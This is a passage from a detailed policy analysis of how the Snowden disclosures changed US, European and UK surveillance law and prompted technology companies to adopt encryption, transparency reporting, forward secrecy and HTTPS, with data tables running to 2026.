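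The act still allowed people to sue the government, and EFF did so in *Jewel v. NSA*, again using Klein's evidence. In 2015 a judge found that Klein could not establish from his own knowledge what the secret room was for, and the case eventually failed. Klein complained in Mayer's article that the companies had received immunity while Obama had prosecuted only whistleblowers.

### Restraint or legalisation

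On one reading, the disclosures brought a secret programme under the law. Since 2008 a court has had to approve the rules, and legislators have been able to read and amend the statute. The 2008 act also required the government to get a court order before targeting an American abroad, which the 1978 law had not. It ordered a review too, which the inspectors general of five agencies published as the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The review found that the programme had received too little legal scrutiny at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a Times report quoted by Nancy Pelosi's office in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). Much of the detail stayed classified until the Times sued for it, as the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General acknowledged when it released a fuller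 version.

On the other reading, Congress legalised what the Times had exposed. Wiretapping Americans' international calls without a warrant had been a crime under FISA. After 2008 the NSA could lawfully collect many of the same calls by targeting the foreigner on the line, and for purposes well beyond counterterrorism. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor whom Mayer interviewed, saw a broader "bipartisan normalization and legitimization" of surveillance under Bush and Obama. Immunity strengthens this reading because it ended the lawsuits most likely to establish whether the companies had broken the law.

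These readings differ mostly in what they compare the 2008 act with. The act was stricter than the secret programme in several ways, but looser than the 1978 law that the programme had evaded. The secret programme is the better baseline for measuring what the disclosures changed, because without them it would probably have continued for some time, though perhaps not unchanged. Comey's revolt had already brought part of it under court oversight, and officials had a reasonable case for updating a law that could require a warrant to read an email between two foreigners if it was stored in the United States.

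The phone companies' response is more direct evidence of what the Times story changed. According to a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, one company that had been supplying phone records on the president's authority became uneasy after the story and wanted a court order compelling it to supply them. The FISA court issued one in May 2006, which allowed the bulk collection to continue. The public did not learn of the order until 2013.

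## Snowden and surveillance law, 2013 to 2026

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret FISA court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls for three months. The court had been issuing such orders since 2006. On 6 June the Guardian and the Washington Post described PRISM, the part of Section 702 surveillance in which the NSA obtains emails and other messages from companies such as Google and Facebook.

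The source was Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton who worked at an NSA site in Hawaii. He had copied files from the agency's network, flown to Hong Kong in May and given them to a few journalists, including Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras. The number of files is still uncertain. The House Intelligence Committee later said he copied 1.5 million, while Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, guessed that journalists had received between 50,000 and 200,000. Newspapers published only a small fraction of them.

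James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged the phone records order almost immediately, so Congress and the courts could debate whether the programme was lawful and useful without first establishing that it existed. They reached very different conclusions about phone records and Section 702.

### Phone records

Under the Section 215 orders, phone companies gave the NSA the numbers on each call, the time and the duration, but not what anyone said. The agency kept the records for five years. Analysts could search a number if they had a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it was linked to a terrorist group. They could then see the records of every number it had been in contact with, those numbers' contacts, and one step further.

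The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated how quickly this grows. If every number has 75 new contacts, one search reaches 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second, and 421,875 at the third. The NSA started from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but 300 searches of that size could reach about 127 million numbers if none overlapped.

In its January 2014 report, the board said it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. It knew of one case in seven years in which the records had arguably helped identify an unknown terrorism suspect, and thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The other two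 disagreed on the law and would have kept the programme with more safeguards. President Obama had already limited searches to two steps and asked the FISA court to approve each starting number.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued within a week of the Guardian's story. Four months earlier, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs, like those in *Laird v. Tatum*, could not prove that the surveillance had affected them. The ACLU could use the leaked order as proof because it was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named there. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court in New York accepted on 7 May 2015 that the government had collected the ACLU's records, and held that the programme was illegal. Section 215 covered records "relevant" to an authorised investigation, and the judges did not believe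 Congress had meant that word to cover everybody's calls. They did not decide the constitutional question or order an immediate stop, because Section 215 was due to expire in three weeks.

That deadline also allows an unusually good before-and-after comparison. Section 215 had last come up for renewal in May 2011. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee and knew about the programme, warned that when Americans learned how the government secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." Secrecy rules prevented him from explaining, and the Senate extended the section by 72 to 23 without new limits. In March 2013, Wyden asked Clapper at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." After the leak, he apologised for the reply, calling it "clearly erroneous."

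In 2015 the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, again wanted to renew Section 215 of the Patriot Act without changes, but he could not get the votes. The section lapsed on 1 June, and the next day the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 to 32. The House had already approved it by 338 to 88. Congress had faced the same law and the same kind of deadline in 2011, and reached a different result once members could discuss the programme in public. Other things had also changed since 2011, including the balance of the parties, but none seems to have mattered as much as the public discussion.

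The act made these changes:

- It banned bulk collection under Section 215 and two related powers. Each request now had to start from a specific term, such as a phone number or an account, that narrowed it as far as reasonably practicable.
- Phone companies kept their own records. With a court order based on reasonable suspicion of a link to international terrorism, the NSA could get the records of one number and of two further steps of contacts, for up to 180 days at a time.
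- The FISA court had to appoint an outside expert when a case raised a new or significant legal question, unless it explained why that would be inappropriate.
- Officials had to review the court's significant opinions for release and publish yearly statistics.
- Section 215 would expire again in December 2019.

The act did little to Section 702 and nothing to the surveillance that the NSA conducts abroad under presidential orders alone.

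Bulk collection ended on 29 November 2015. The replacement was supposed to be narrow, but it covered both a target's contacts and those people's contacts, which still took in a great many people. The NSA received about 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to the government's yearly transparency reports. The 2018 total came from 11 targets, an average of nearly 40 million records each. These counts include duplicates, but the 2018 records still contained about 19 million distinct phone numbers or other identifiers.

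In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every phone record it had received since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to hold and it could not separate them from the rest. It shut the programme down in early 2019. A year later the oversight board reported that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. One led agents to check a person and drop the matter, and the other led to an investigation.

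The Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the power permanently. Congress extended Section 215 to March 2020. The House and Senate then passed different bills, and the House gave up on a compromise in May after Trump threatened a veto. He objected to the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, not to the collection of phone records. Congress has never revived the section. The government can still use an older and narrower power to obtain business records with a FISA court order. In ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), records obtained under that part of FISA contained 268,369 unique identifiers in 2025, up from 63,260 a year earlier but still far below the 19 million.

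In 2013, officials defended the bulk phone-records programme by pointing to Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted with three other men of sending $10,900 to Somalia to support the militant group al-Shabaab. Snowden's disclosure enabled Moalin to challenge the programme's legality, and in *United States v. Moalin* (2020) an appeals court ruled that the collection had violated FISA and might well have been unconstitutional. It upheld the convictions anyway, because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges added that the classified record did not support any impression officials had given that the programme played a larger part in the case.

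Without Snowden, the NSA might eventually have dropped the programme in secret, as it did with SHAMROCK. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that some NSA officials had wanted to abandon it before the leak because its costs outweighed its benefits. Their proposal had not reached Alexander, who would probably have opposed it. Even if the agency had dropped the programme, it could have started again without telling anyone, which the 2015 act now forbids.

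### Section 702 after the disclosures

Section 702 fared much better in Congress, partly because it targets foreigners abroad, who do not vote in US elections, and partly because it seemed to work. In a second report, published in July 2014, the oversight board found that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on Section 702, and that it had helped to uncover plots. The board considered the core of the programme lawful but worried about how agencies searched the collected data for information about Americans.

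Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018 for six years. The new law required written rules for searching the data, subject to the FISA court's approval. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of a search for an American in an ordinary criminal investigation. Official reports for the following years record no such order, although the FISA court identified searches that needed one. In 2017, after telling the court about repeated violations, the NSA had stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's address. It did so on its own initiative, and the 2018 law let it resume if it first notified Congress.

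Congress next renewed the law in April 2024, for only two years. An amendment that would have required a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress instead made 56 smaller changes to the law, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). FBI employees must now write down a reason for each search for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. They may search purely for evidence of a crime only in narrow circumstances. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days.

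The same law widened collection. It added drug trafficking to the permitted purposes, and in April 2025 the FISA court approved surveillance on that basis after rejecting a first version. It also let the government demand help from businesses that merely have access to equipment used to carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, told Congress that this vastly expanded the programme's potential reach.

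The government began publishing the number of targets because of the disclosures, so the series starts in 2013. A target can be a person, a group or a foreign power. The FBI column counts the different search terms agents used to look for Americans in each reporting year, which runs from December to November.

| Year | Section 702 targets | FBI search terms for Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 89,138 | Not published |
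| 2014 | 92,707 | Not published |
| 2015 | 94,368 | Not published |
| 2016 | 106,469 | Not published |
| 2017 | 129,080 | Not published |
| 2018 | 164,770 | Not published |
| 2019 | 204,968 | Not published |
| 2020 | 202,723 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 232,432 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 246,073 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

The number of targets has almost quadrupled since Snowden's disclosures. There is no sign in the figures that exposure reduced collection, and the largest yearly increase came in 2025. Some growth would be likely under any law, since more people use US services and one person may have several accounts. ODNI counts each phone number or address as a separate target until it knows they belong to the same person.

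The FBI's searches, by contrast, fell sharply after 2021. A few large batches of searches about a foreign cyberattack inflated the 2021 total, making up more than half of it, but the fall is far too large for that to explain. It also began well before the 2024 law. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its systems to leave out Section 702 data unless an agent asked for it, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. By then the FISA court had found many improper searches, including searches for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The public could read about them because officials had released the court's opinions, a practice the 2015 act had made much more routine. Snowden's disclosure plausibly contributed to these limits on the FBI, but indirectly, and the court was responsible for much of the change.

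The latest figures call for caution. The FBI counts every search in a batch as a search for an American if any one of them is, which makes the total too high. It also receives data on only about 3% of the targets, so its searches never covered the whole collection. However, the Brennan Center cites press reports that the FISA court found the FBI using a filtering tool to search for Americans without following the 2024 rules, and that the NSA and CIA have similar tools. If the official count omits those searches, the real fall is smaller than reported. The reported opinion was still classified when the center described it.

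Defendants have had little success against Section 702. Agron Hasbajrami, for example, had pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. In a ruling released in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching for his messages, but his conviction stood, as in *Moalin*.

### How Section 702 lapsed

The 2024 renewal was due to expire in April 2026. President Trump wanted an extension without changes, but two attempts to extend it failed in the House because of Republican defections. On 29 April the House passed a three-year extension by 235 to 191, but passing it in the Senate would be difficult, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. Congress instead extended the law by 45 days. Wyden agreed only after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to press for the release of a recent FISA court opinion, according to Nextgov's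 *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

Two disputes then took up the 45 days. Tulsi Gabbard resigned as Director of National Intelligence, and in early June Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, to run the office temporarily. Many Democrats who had supported Section 702 would not vote to give the power to an administration that put a loyalist with no obvious intelligence background in that post. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) recounts how their support collapsed. EFF, which had campaigned against the law for years, wrote that it ironically had Pulte to thank.

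Trump also wanted Congress to attach the SAVE Act, a bill to tighten voter registration that did not have the votes to pass alone, to the renewal. A last bill to move the deadline to 2 July failed with opposition from both parties, and the law lapsed at the end of 12 June. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the lapse mostly on Trump's demand for the SAVE Act.

Collection did not stop, because any order in force when Section 702 lapses continues by law until it expires. Lawmakers and their aides have said that the FISA court approved a year of surveillance in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits, and that the court can still enforce its orders. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.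 After that, unless Congress acts, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target under the stricter 1978 rules. Requiring that for roughly 350,000 targets would end the programme in anything like its present form.

Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order that would authorise surveillance to fill the gap, if necessary. Such an order would bring back something like Bush's 2001 arrangement.

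Congress had not restored Section 702 by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties hope to renew it before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to put the renewal in the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to move quickly because next year's Congress would pass "a very different 702." The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations wrote to congressional leaders on 12 November to oppose the plan (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). The published accounts of the negotiations, the latest being *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), left open whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

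This lapse is hard to credit to Snowden, because it came 13 years after his disclosure and followed two renewals. His documents helped create the coalition that wants a warrant rule, which made each renewal harder but had never been large enough to stop one. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the 2013 disclosures as probably the last time surveillance powers were a mainstream topic in the United States.

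The sunset clauses made a bigger difference. Critics of a permanent power have to pass a bill to limit it, and leaders can decline to hold a vote. If the power has an expiry date, its supporters have to pass a bill to keep it, so inaction favours the critics. This let a minority that could never have repealed Section 215 get the USA FREEDOM Act. But deadlines do not reliably favour privacy. Congress extended Section 702 with no new limits in December 2012, six months before PRISM became public, and used the 2024 deadline to widen it. In both 2020 and 2026, a president's dispute about something else finally stopped renewal.

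### Europe

Most of the people whose messages the NSA collects under Section 702 are foreigners, and US law gave them almost no way to object. Europeans had one indirect route through EU law, which lets companies send personal data to another country only if the data stays adequately protected there. Since 2000, an agreement called Safe Harbour had treated participating American companies as meeting that test.

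Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator in June 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could get at it. His complaint relied on the PRISM stories. On 6 October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, which more than 4,000 companies were using. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. The EU and the United States negotiated a successor, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down in July 2020. In this ruling, known as *Schrems II*, the judges found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent body with the power to order a remedy.

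The United States responded with an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. It requires US agencies to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, whatever the nationality of the people affected, and sets up a review court inside the Justice Department that can order agencies to delete data. The European Commission accepted the order in July 2023 as the basis for the current EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who brought it appealed.

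So a foreign court, acting on a complaint that drew on leaked slides, extracted promises for non-Americans that Congress had never seriously considered. The practical value of those promises is harder to judge. ODNI cites a September 2025 review in which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that agencies had updated their policies as required. But Trump had removed the board's three Democratic members that January, leaving only one member. A president could also withdraw the order without anyone's approval. Meanwhile, the number of Section 702 targets rose by more than 100,000 between 2022 and 2025.

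Britain mostly legalised the practices that Snowden exposed. His files described Tempora, a programme in which the UK's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, copied traffic from undersea cables. Campaign groups took GCHQ to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled against one of those services for the first time. It found that GCHQ's rules for using data from the NSA had been unlawful because they were secret. The rules had become lawful in December 2014, when the government described them during the case, so GCHQ did not have to change the practice.

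The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 did something similar on a larger scale, giving explicit legal authority to bulk interception, bulk hacking and the collection of large personal datasets, some of which had rested on vague older laws that few members of Parliament understood. It also created a new power to make internet companies keep records for up to a year of the services each customer connects to. In return, the Act requires a judge to approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them, a real safeguard that had no equivalent in Britain before 2013.

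In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that the UK's bulk interception system, as it stood when Snowden exposed it, had violated the right to privacy. The court gave three reasons: a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, applications did not describe the kinds of search terms that analysts would use, and analysts could use terms linked to particular people without prior authorisation. It also found too little protection for journalists' material. The campaigners won the case, but the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards at each stage, and it set out what those safeguards must cover.

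A German parliamentary inquiry prompted by the disclosures showed that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had been monitoring foreigners abroad with little legal basis. In 2016 parliament passed a law authorizing the monitoring. Journalists and press freedom groups challenged it, and in May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down its main provisions. The court held that the German constitution also protects the privacy of communications for foreigners abroad, a position US courts have not accepted for Section 702 targets. It gave parliament until the end of 2021 to revise the law. The new version created an independent control council with judges who approve surveillance in advance, but still allowed the BND to monitor up to 30% of the world's network capacity.

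### Claims of damage

James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in January 2014 that Snowden had carried out the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history and that terrorists were changing how they communicated. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that most of the files Snowden took had nothing to do with individual privacy and concerned military and intelligence programmes of value to US adversaries.

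Little of the evidence is public. The Defense Intelligence Agency called the scale of the losses "staggering" in a December 2013 assessment, but almost all of the released copy is blacked out. The House committee's full report came out in December 2016 with most of the details of the damage removed. Clapper made one of the more specific public claims in 2015. He said that after press coverage of a programme recording phone calls in Afghanistan, the Afghan government shut it down and US troops lost an important source of warnings. His account is believable, but officials published no records to support it.

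Other evidence suggests the harm was more limited. Michael Rogers, who became NSA director in 2014, said that some terrorist groups had changed their behaviour but that the situation was not catastrophic. A 2014 study by the security company Flashpoint found that jihadist groups had been using encryption long before 2013 and had not greatly changed their methods since. The study covered only what those groups discussed or released online, so it might have missed changes they did not mention there.

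How accurately officials described the benefits of surveillance affects how far to trust their claims about the damage from the leaks. In June 2013 Alexander said that the exposed programmes had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities. Under questioning that October, he accepted that only 13 of them had any connection to the United States and that phone records had been decisive in perhaps one or two, including Moalin's case. The claims of damage could still be true. Agencies often cannot prove a loss without revealing more, so outsiders may be unable to tell a true claim from an exaggerated one. The leaks probably did some harm, perhaps serious, but nobody without access to classified material can measure it.

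The phone records order, which was a few pages long, and the PRISM slides supported most of the legal changes described here. Much of the damage officials alleged came from files about foreign operations, which contributed little to the lawsuits or bills. A smaller disclosure might have led to nearly as much legal reform with less harm to intelligence work, though Snowden could not have known in advance which documents would matter.

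### Activity before and after

| Programme | Legal change | Measured before | Measured after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA bulk phone records | Banned by the USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | All call records of the companies under order, with fewer than 300 starting numbers searched in 2012 | Bulk collection ended November 2015 |
| Replacement phone records programme | Created in 2015, lapsed in March 2020 | 534 million records in 2017 | None after the shutdown in early 2019 |
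| Section 702 collection | Renewed in 2018 and 2024, lapsed in June 2026 | 89,138 targets in 2013 | 349,823 targets in 2025, with existing orders running to March 2027 |
| FBI searches for Americans | FBI rules of 2021–22, then the 2024 law | 2,964,643 terms in the year to November 2021 | 7,413 in the year to November 2025, possibly an undercount |
| US access to Europeans' data | Two EU-US agreements struck down, a third in force since 2023 | No public count | No public count |
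| UK bulk interception | Explicit legal authority and approval by judges, 2016 | No public count of messages | No public count of messages |
| German foreign surveillance | Legalised in 2016, struck down in 2020, rewritten in 2021 | No public count of messages | No public count, with a legal ceiling of 30% of global network capacity |

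## Snowden and the technology companies

Congress took two years to change the law on phone records, but some technology companies changed their systems within months. Their speed depended largely on how the NSA had been getting their users' data. Snowden's documents described two very different methods.

### Orders and taps

Under PRISM, which relies on Section 702, the government orders companies to hand over the communications of chosen foreign targets. The Washington Post's stories, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post*, drew on 41 internal slides that listed nine companies, from Microsoft, which joined first in 2007, to Apple, which joined last after holding out for more than five years. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft accounted for 98% of what PRISM produced, and nearly one in seven NSA intelligence reports used material from PRISM.

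According to the slides, the NSA collected data "directly from the servers" of these companies. The companies denied this and said they answered only specific legal demands. The Post suggested that the slides may have been imprecise, since another classified document described analysts sending instructions to equipment on company premises. Companies could contest an order but could not lawfully ignore it. Yahoo refused an order in 2007, lost in the FISA court, and began to comply in 2008 under threat of fines of $250,000 a day.

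The Post described the other method at the end of October 2013. In an operation called MUSCULAR, the NSA and Britain's GCHQ secretly copied data from the private fibre-optic links between Google's data centres and from those between Yahoo's. Google already encrypted much of the traffic between its users and its servers, but removed the encryption once the data was inside its network. The data centres constantly sent each other copies of what they held, and Yahoo's sometimes transmitted a user's entire email archive. In one 30-day period, the NSA sent about 181 million new records from these taps to its headquarters.

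The agencies tapped the links outside the United States, where the FISA court has no jurisdiction and the NSA could presume that anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, disputed the report, saying the agency was "not authorized" to do this and had to go through a court, according to PBS's *Snowden documents reveal that the NSA tapped Google and Yahoo data centers*. That was a fair description of PRISM, but it did not address collection abroad.

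### Encrypting the links

In 2012, the year before the first Snowden stories, Google approved a plan to encrypt the links between its data centres. It sped up the work in June 2013 because of the controversy over PRISM, and by September it expected to finish months ahead of schedule, according to HeraldNet's *Google tries to thwart Internet spying*, a reprint of a Post story. The MUSCULAR story came out several weeks later, so it cannot have caused Google's decision. The disclosures sped up a project that Google would probably have completed anyway.

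Yahoo is a better test because it had announced no plans to encrypt its links when the Post published its story. Its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, promised 19 days later, on 18 November, to encrypt all traffic between its data centres by the end of March 2014, and the company met that deadline. In December Microsoft promised to do the same by the end of 2014. Its general counsel, Brad Smith, compared government snooping to sophisticated malware.

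The taps made the companies victims, because the NSA had gone around the systems they had built for answering court orders. *How we know the NSA had access to internal Google and Yahoo* (2013), on the privacy blog pogowasright, quotes an angry post by Mike Hearn of Google's security team, who defended the warrant system and wrote that the team had designed its own system "to keep criminals out." The companies controlled the equipment at both ends of the links, so they could encrypt the traffic without asking a court, a legislature or their customers. EFF added some outside pressure by publishing a scorecard of companies' encryption, citing MUSCULAR to explain why encryption mattered.

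Companies may also have fixed the links quickly partly because doing so was cheap and took nothing away from their products. Google would not say what its project cost, but encryption by then required little computing power. When Google switched Gmail to encrypted connections in 2010, its engineers found that encryption took less than 1% of the processing power of the machines handling the traffic.

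### Reporting on government orders

Companies had far less freedom to respond to PRISM, because they could not refuse valid orders and secrecy rules prevented them from saying how many they received. Google had published counts of ordinary government requests since 2010, but the counts excluded FISA orders. In June 2013, Google and Microsoft asked the FISA court for permission to disclose more. Yahoo published its first transparency report that September, which listed 12,444 US government requests covering 40,322 accounts so far that year.

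The Justice Department settled with Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn in January 2014, letting them report roughly how many FISA orders and national security letters (FBI demands for records that need no judge's approval) they received. A company could report the two separately in bands of 1,000 or combined in bands of 250. Figures on FISA orders had to be at least six months old, and a company had to wait two years before counting its first order for a new service.

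With these bands, a company that had received three FISA orders and one that had received 900 would both report "0–999." The USA FREEDOM Act wrote similar options into law in 2015, with some narrower bands. Twitter sued to publish exact numbers but lost in the appeals court in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

The settlement came more than seven months after the first PRISM story and changed only what companies could publish. The companies plainly wanted to repair their reputations after both disclosures, but they could stop only the tapping, not the orders.

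### Phones and messages

Encrypting the data on a cable protects users from someone tapping it, but the company can still read the data and a government can still demand it. Pace Law Library notes that Google began encrypting its cloud storage customers' data by default in August 2013 and assured them that it did not give its key to any government. But as long as Google managed the key, it could decrypt the data in response to a lawful order, and a company can rule that out only by giving up its own access to the data.

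iOS 8, which Apple released in September 2014, encrypted much of the data on its phones with a key that depended on the user's passcode. Apple said it could no longer extract that data for the police. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after paying someone else to break in. But Apple could still read most users' iCloud backups, so investigators could often get copies of the same material from its servers.

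Google announced default encryption for Android phones the day after iOS 8 came out, but then relaxed the requirement because encryption slowed some devices down. A year later, Google made it mandatory on capable new phones.

WhatsApp began introducing end-to-end encryption on Android in November 2014 and completed it for all of its more than one billion users in April 2016. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it delivers. This was probably the largest single change to private communication in these years, but it is also one of the hardest to attribute to Snowden's disclosures. Apple's iMessage had used end-to-end encryption since 2011, and WhatsApp's founders had their own reasons to care about privacy. One of them, Jan Koum, often spoke of growing up in Soviet Ukraine, where people assumed that the authorities listened to their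 calls.

### Standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a largely volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, responded to Snowden's disclosures in May 2014 with a short document, RFC 7258. It classifies pervasive monitoring as an attack that engineers should design protocols to resist where they can, regardless of who does it or why. The IETF cannot force anyone to follow its standards, and the document acknowledges that good design may only make monitoring more expensive. But a UCLouvain networking textbook credits the policy with prompting several later IETF projects, including the promotion of forward secrecy.

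Forward secrecy prevents an agency that has recorded encrypted traffic from decrypting it later with the website's permanent private key. In the older method, a browser encrypted the secret for each connection with the matching public key, so an agency that obtained the private key could decrypt all the traffic it had recorded. With forward secrecy, the browser and the website create temporary keys for each connection and then discard them.

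Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018), in *Coming of Age*, tracked the use of forward secrecy in 319 billion connections from universities and research networks, mostly in North America. More than 60% of connections lacked it in 2012, and fewer than 10% did by 2018. Its use was rising slowly before June 2013 and rose steeply straight afterwards. Kotzias and colleagues warn that the timing does not prove that Snowden caused the rise. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that his disclosures affected the companies and organisations that run websites. A sudden improvement in the technology is an unlikely explanation, because more than 80% of browsers and other client programs already supported forward secrecy in 2012, and websites did not need new certificates to switch it on.

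The withdrawal of Dual_EC is stronger evidence, though it affected far fewer people. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. Dual_EC was a method of generating them that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. At each step, it outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of the point sQ and takes the next value of s from the point sP.

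Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. They can look at one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and recover sQ. Multiplying by d then gives them the next secret number:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Someone who knows d can then predict everything the generator produces. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but they could not show that anyone knew d, and NIST kept the standard. On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and the Times soon identified Dual_EC as one of them. Within a week, NIST advised against using it. Later that month the security company RSA, which had made Dual_EC the default in one of its products, told customers to stop using it. NIST formally removed it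 in 2015.

Outsiders had published the flaw in Dual_EC, a random number generator, six years earlier, so the 2013 disclosures mainly added documentary evidence of the NSA's intentions. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency kept d, the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output. Dual_EC was easy to give up because it was slow and had good substitutes.

### The encrypted web

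The most common example of Snowden's effect on technology is the growth of HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages. Someone watching an HTTPS connection can usually see which site a person visits but cannot read the pages or alter them. No single data series covers that growth from before the disclosures to the present, and Google says its own data from before December 2013 is too inaccurate to use.

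The earliest figures come from *The Cost of the "S" in HTTPS* (Naylor, Finamore and colleagues, 2014), which draws on monitoring of about 25,000 homes served by one European internet provider. APNIC's *The Cost of The "S" in HTTPS* (2014) gives their starting point as around 18% of connections. Browser figures for later years come from Let's Encrypt (2017), a free service that issues the certificates websites need for HTTPS, and from *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who helped build the service. The August 2016 figure is from a talk by Josh Aas that Linux.com reported in *Let's Encrypt*, and the June 2017 and early 2020 figures are from Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*.

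| Date | Share using HTTPS | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2012 | About 18% | Connections, one European provider |
| September 2014 | 44.3% | Connections, one European provider |
| 2015 | 30–45% | Page loads in Chrome |
| December 2015 | Under 40% | Page loads in Firefox |
| August 2016 | 45.5% | Page loads in Firefox |
| June 2017 | 58% | Page loads worldwide |
| 2019 | 72–95% | Page loads in Chrome |
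| Early 2020 | 81% | Page loads worldwide |

The apparent dip after 2014 comes from switching between counting connections and counting page loads, because one page load can involve many connections. The HTTPS share in Chrome has been 95–99% since 2020, with little growth, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), Google planned that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users' permission before first opening a public site without HTTPS.

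HTTPS use was already growing before Snowden's disclosures. The sharpest jump in the European connection data came in April 2013, two months before the first story, when Facebook turned on HTTPS for all its users. YouTube's move to HTTPS in 2014 had a similar effect on the volume of encrypted traffic. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that a minority of popular sites accounted for most encrypted page visits, so decisions by a few companies can substantially change the overall figures.

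Smaller sites had different reasons to switch to HTTPS. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public that December, provided free certificates and automated their installation. Its founders had started work in 2012 and merged their two projects in May 2013, so Snowden's disclosures did not prompt the idea. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) credits Let's Encrypt and hosting platforms such as Squarespace for the growth of HTTPS among less popular sites.

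Google also began giving encrypted sites a slight advantage in search rankings in 2014, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started warning users before they typed passwords into unencrypted pages. US government sites switched to HTTPS mainly because of a White House policy, according to 18F's *Tracking the US government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017). Commercial publishers had their own concerns about switching. CNET worried about speed, search ranking and advertising rates, but Justia (2017) reports that all three improved after CNET switched.

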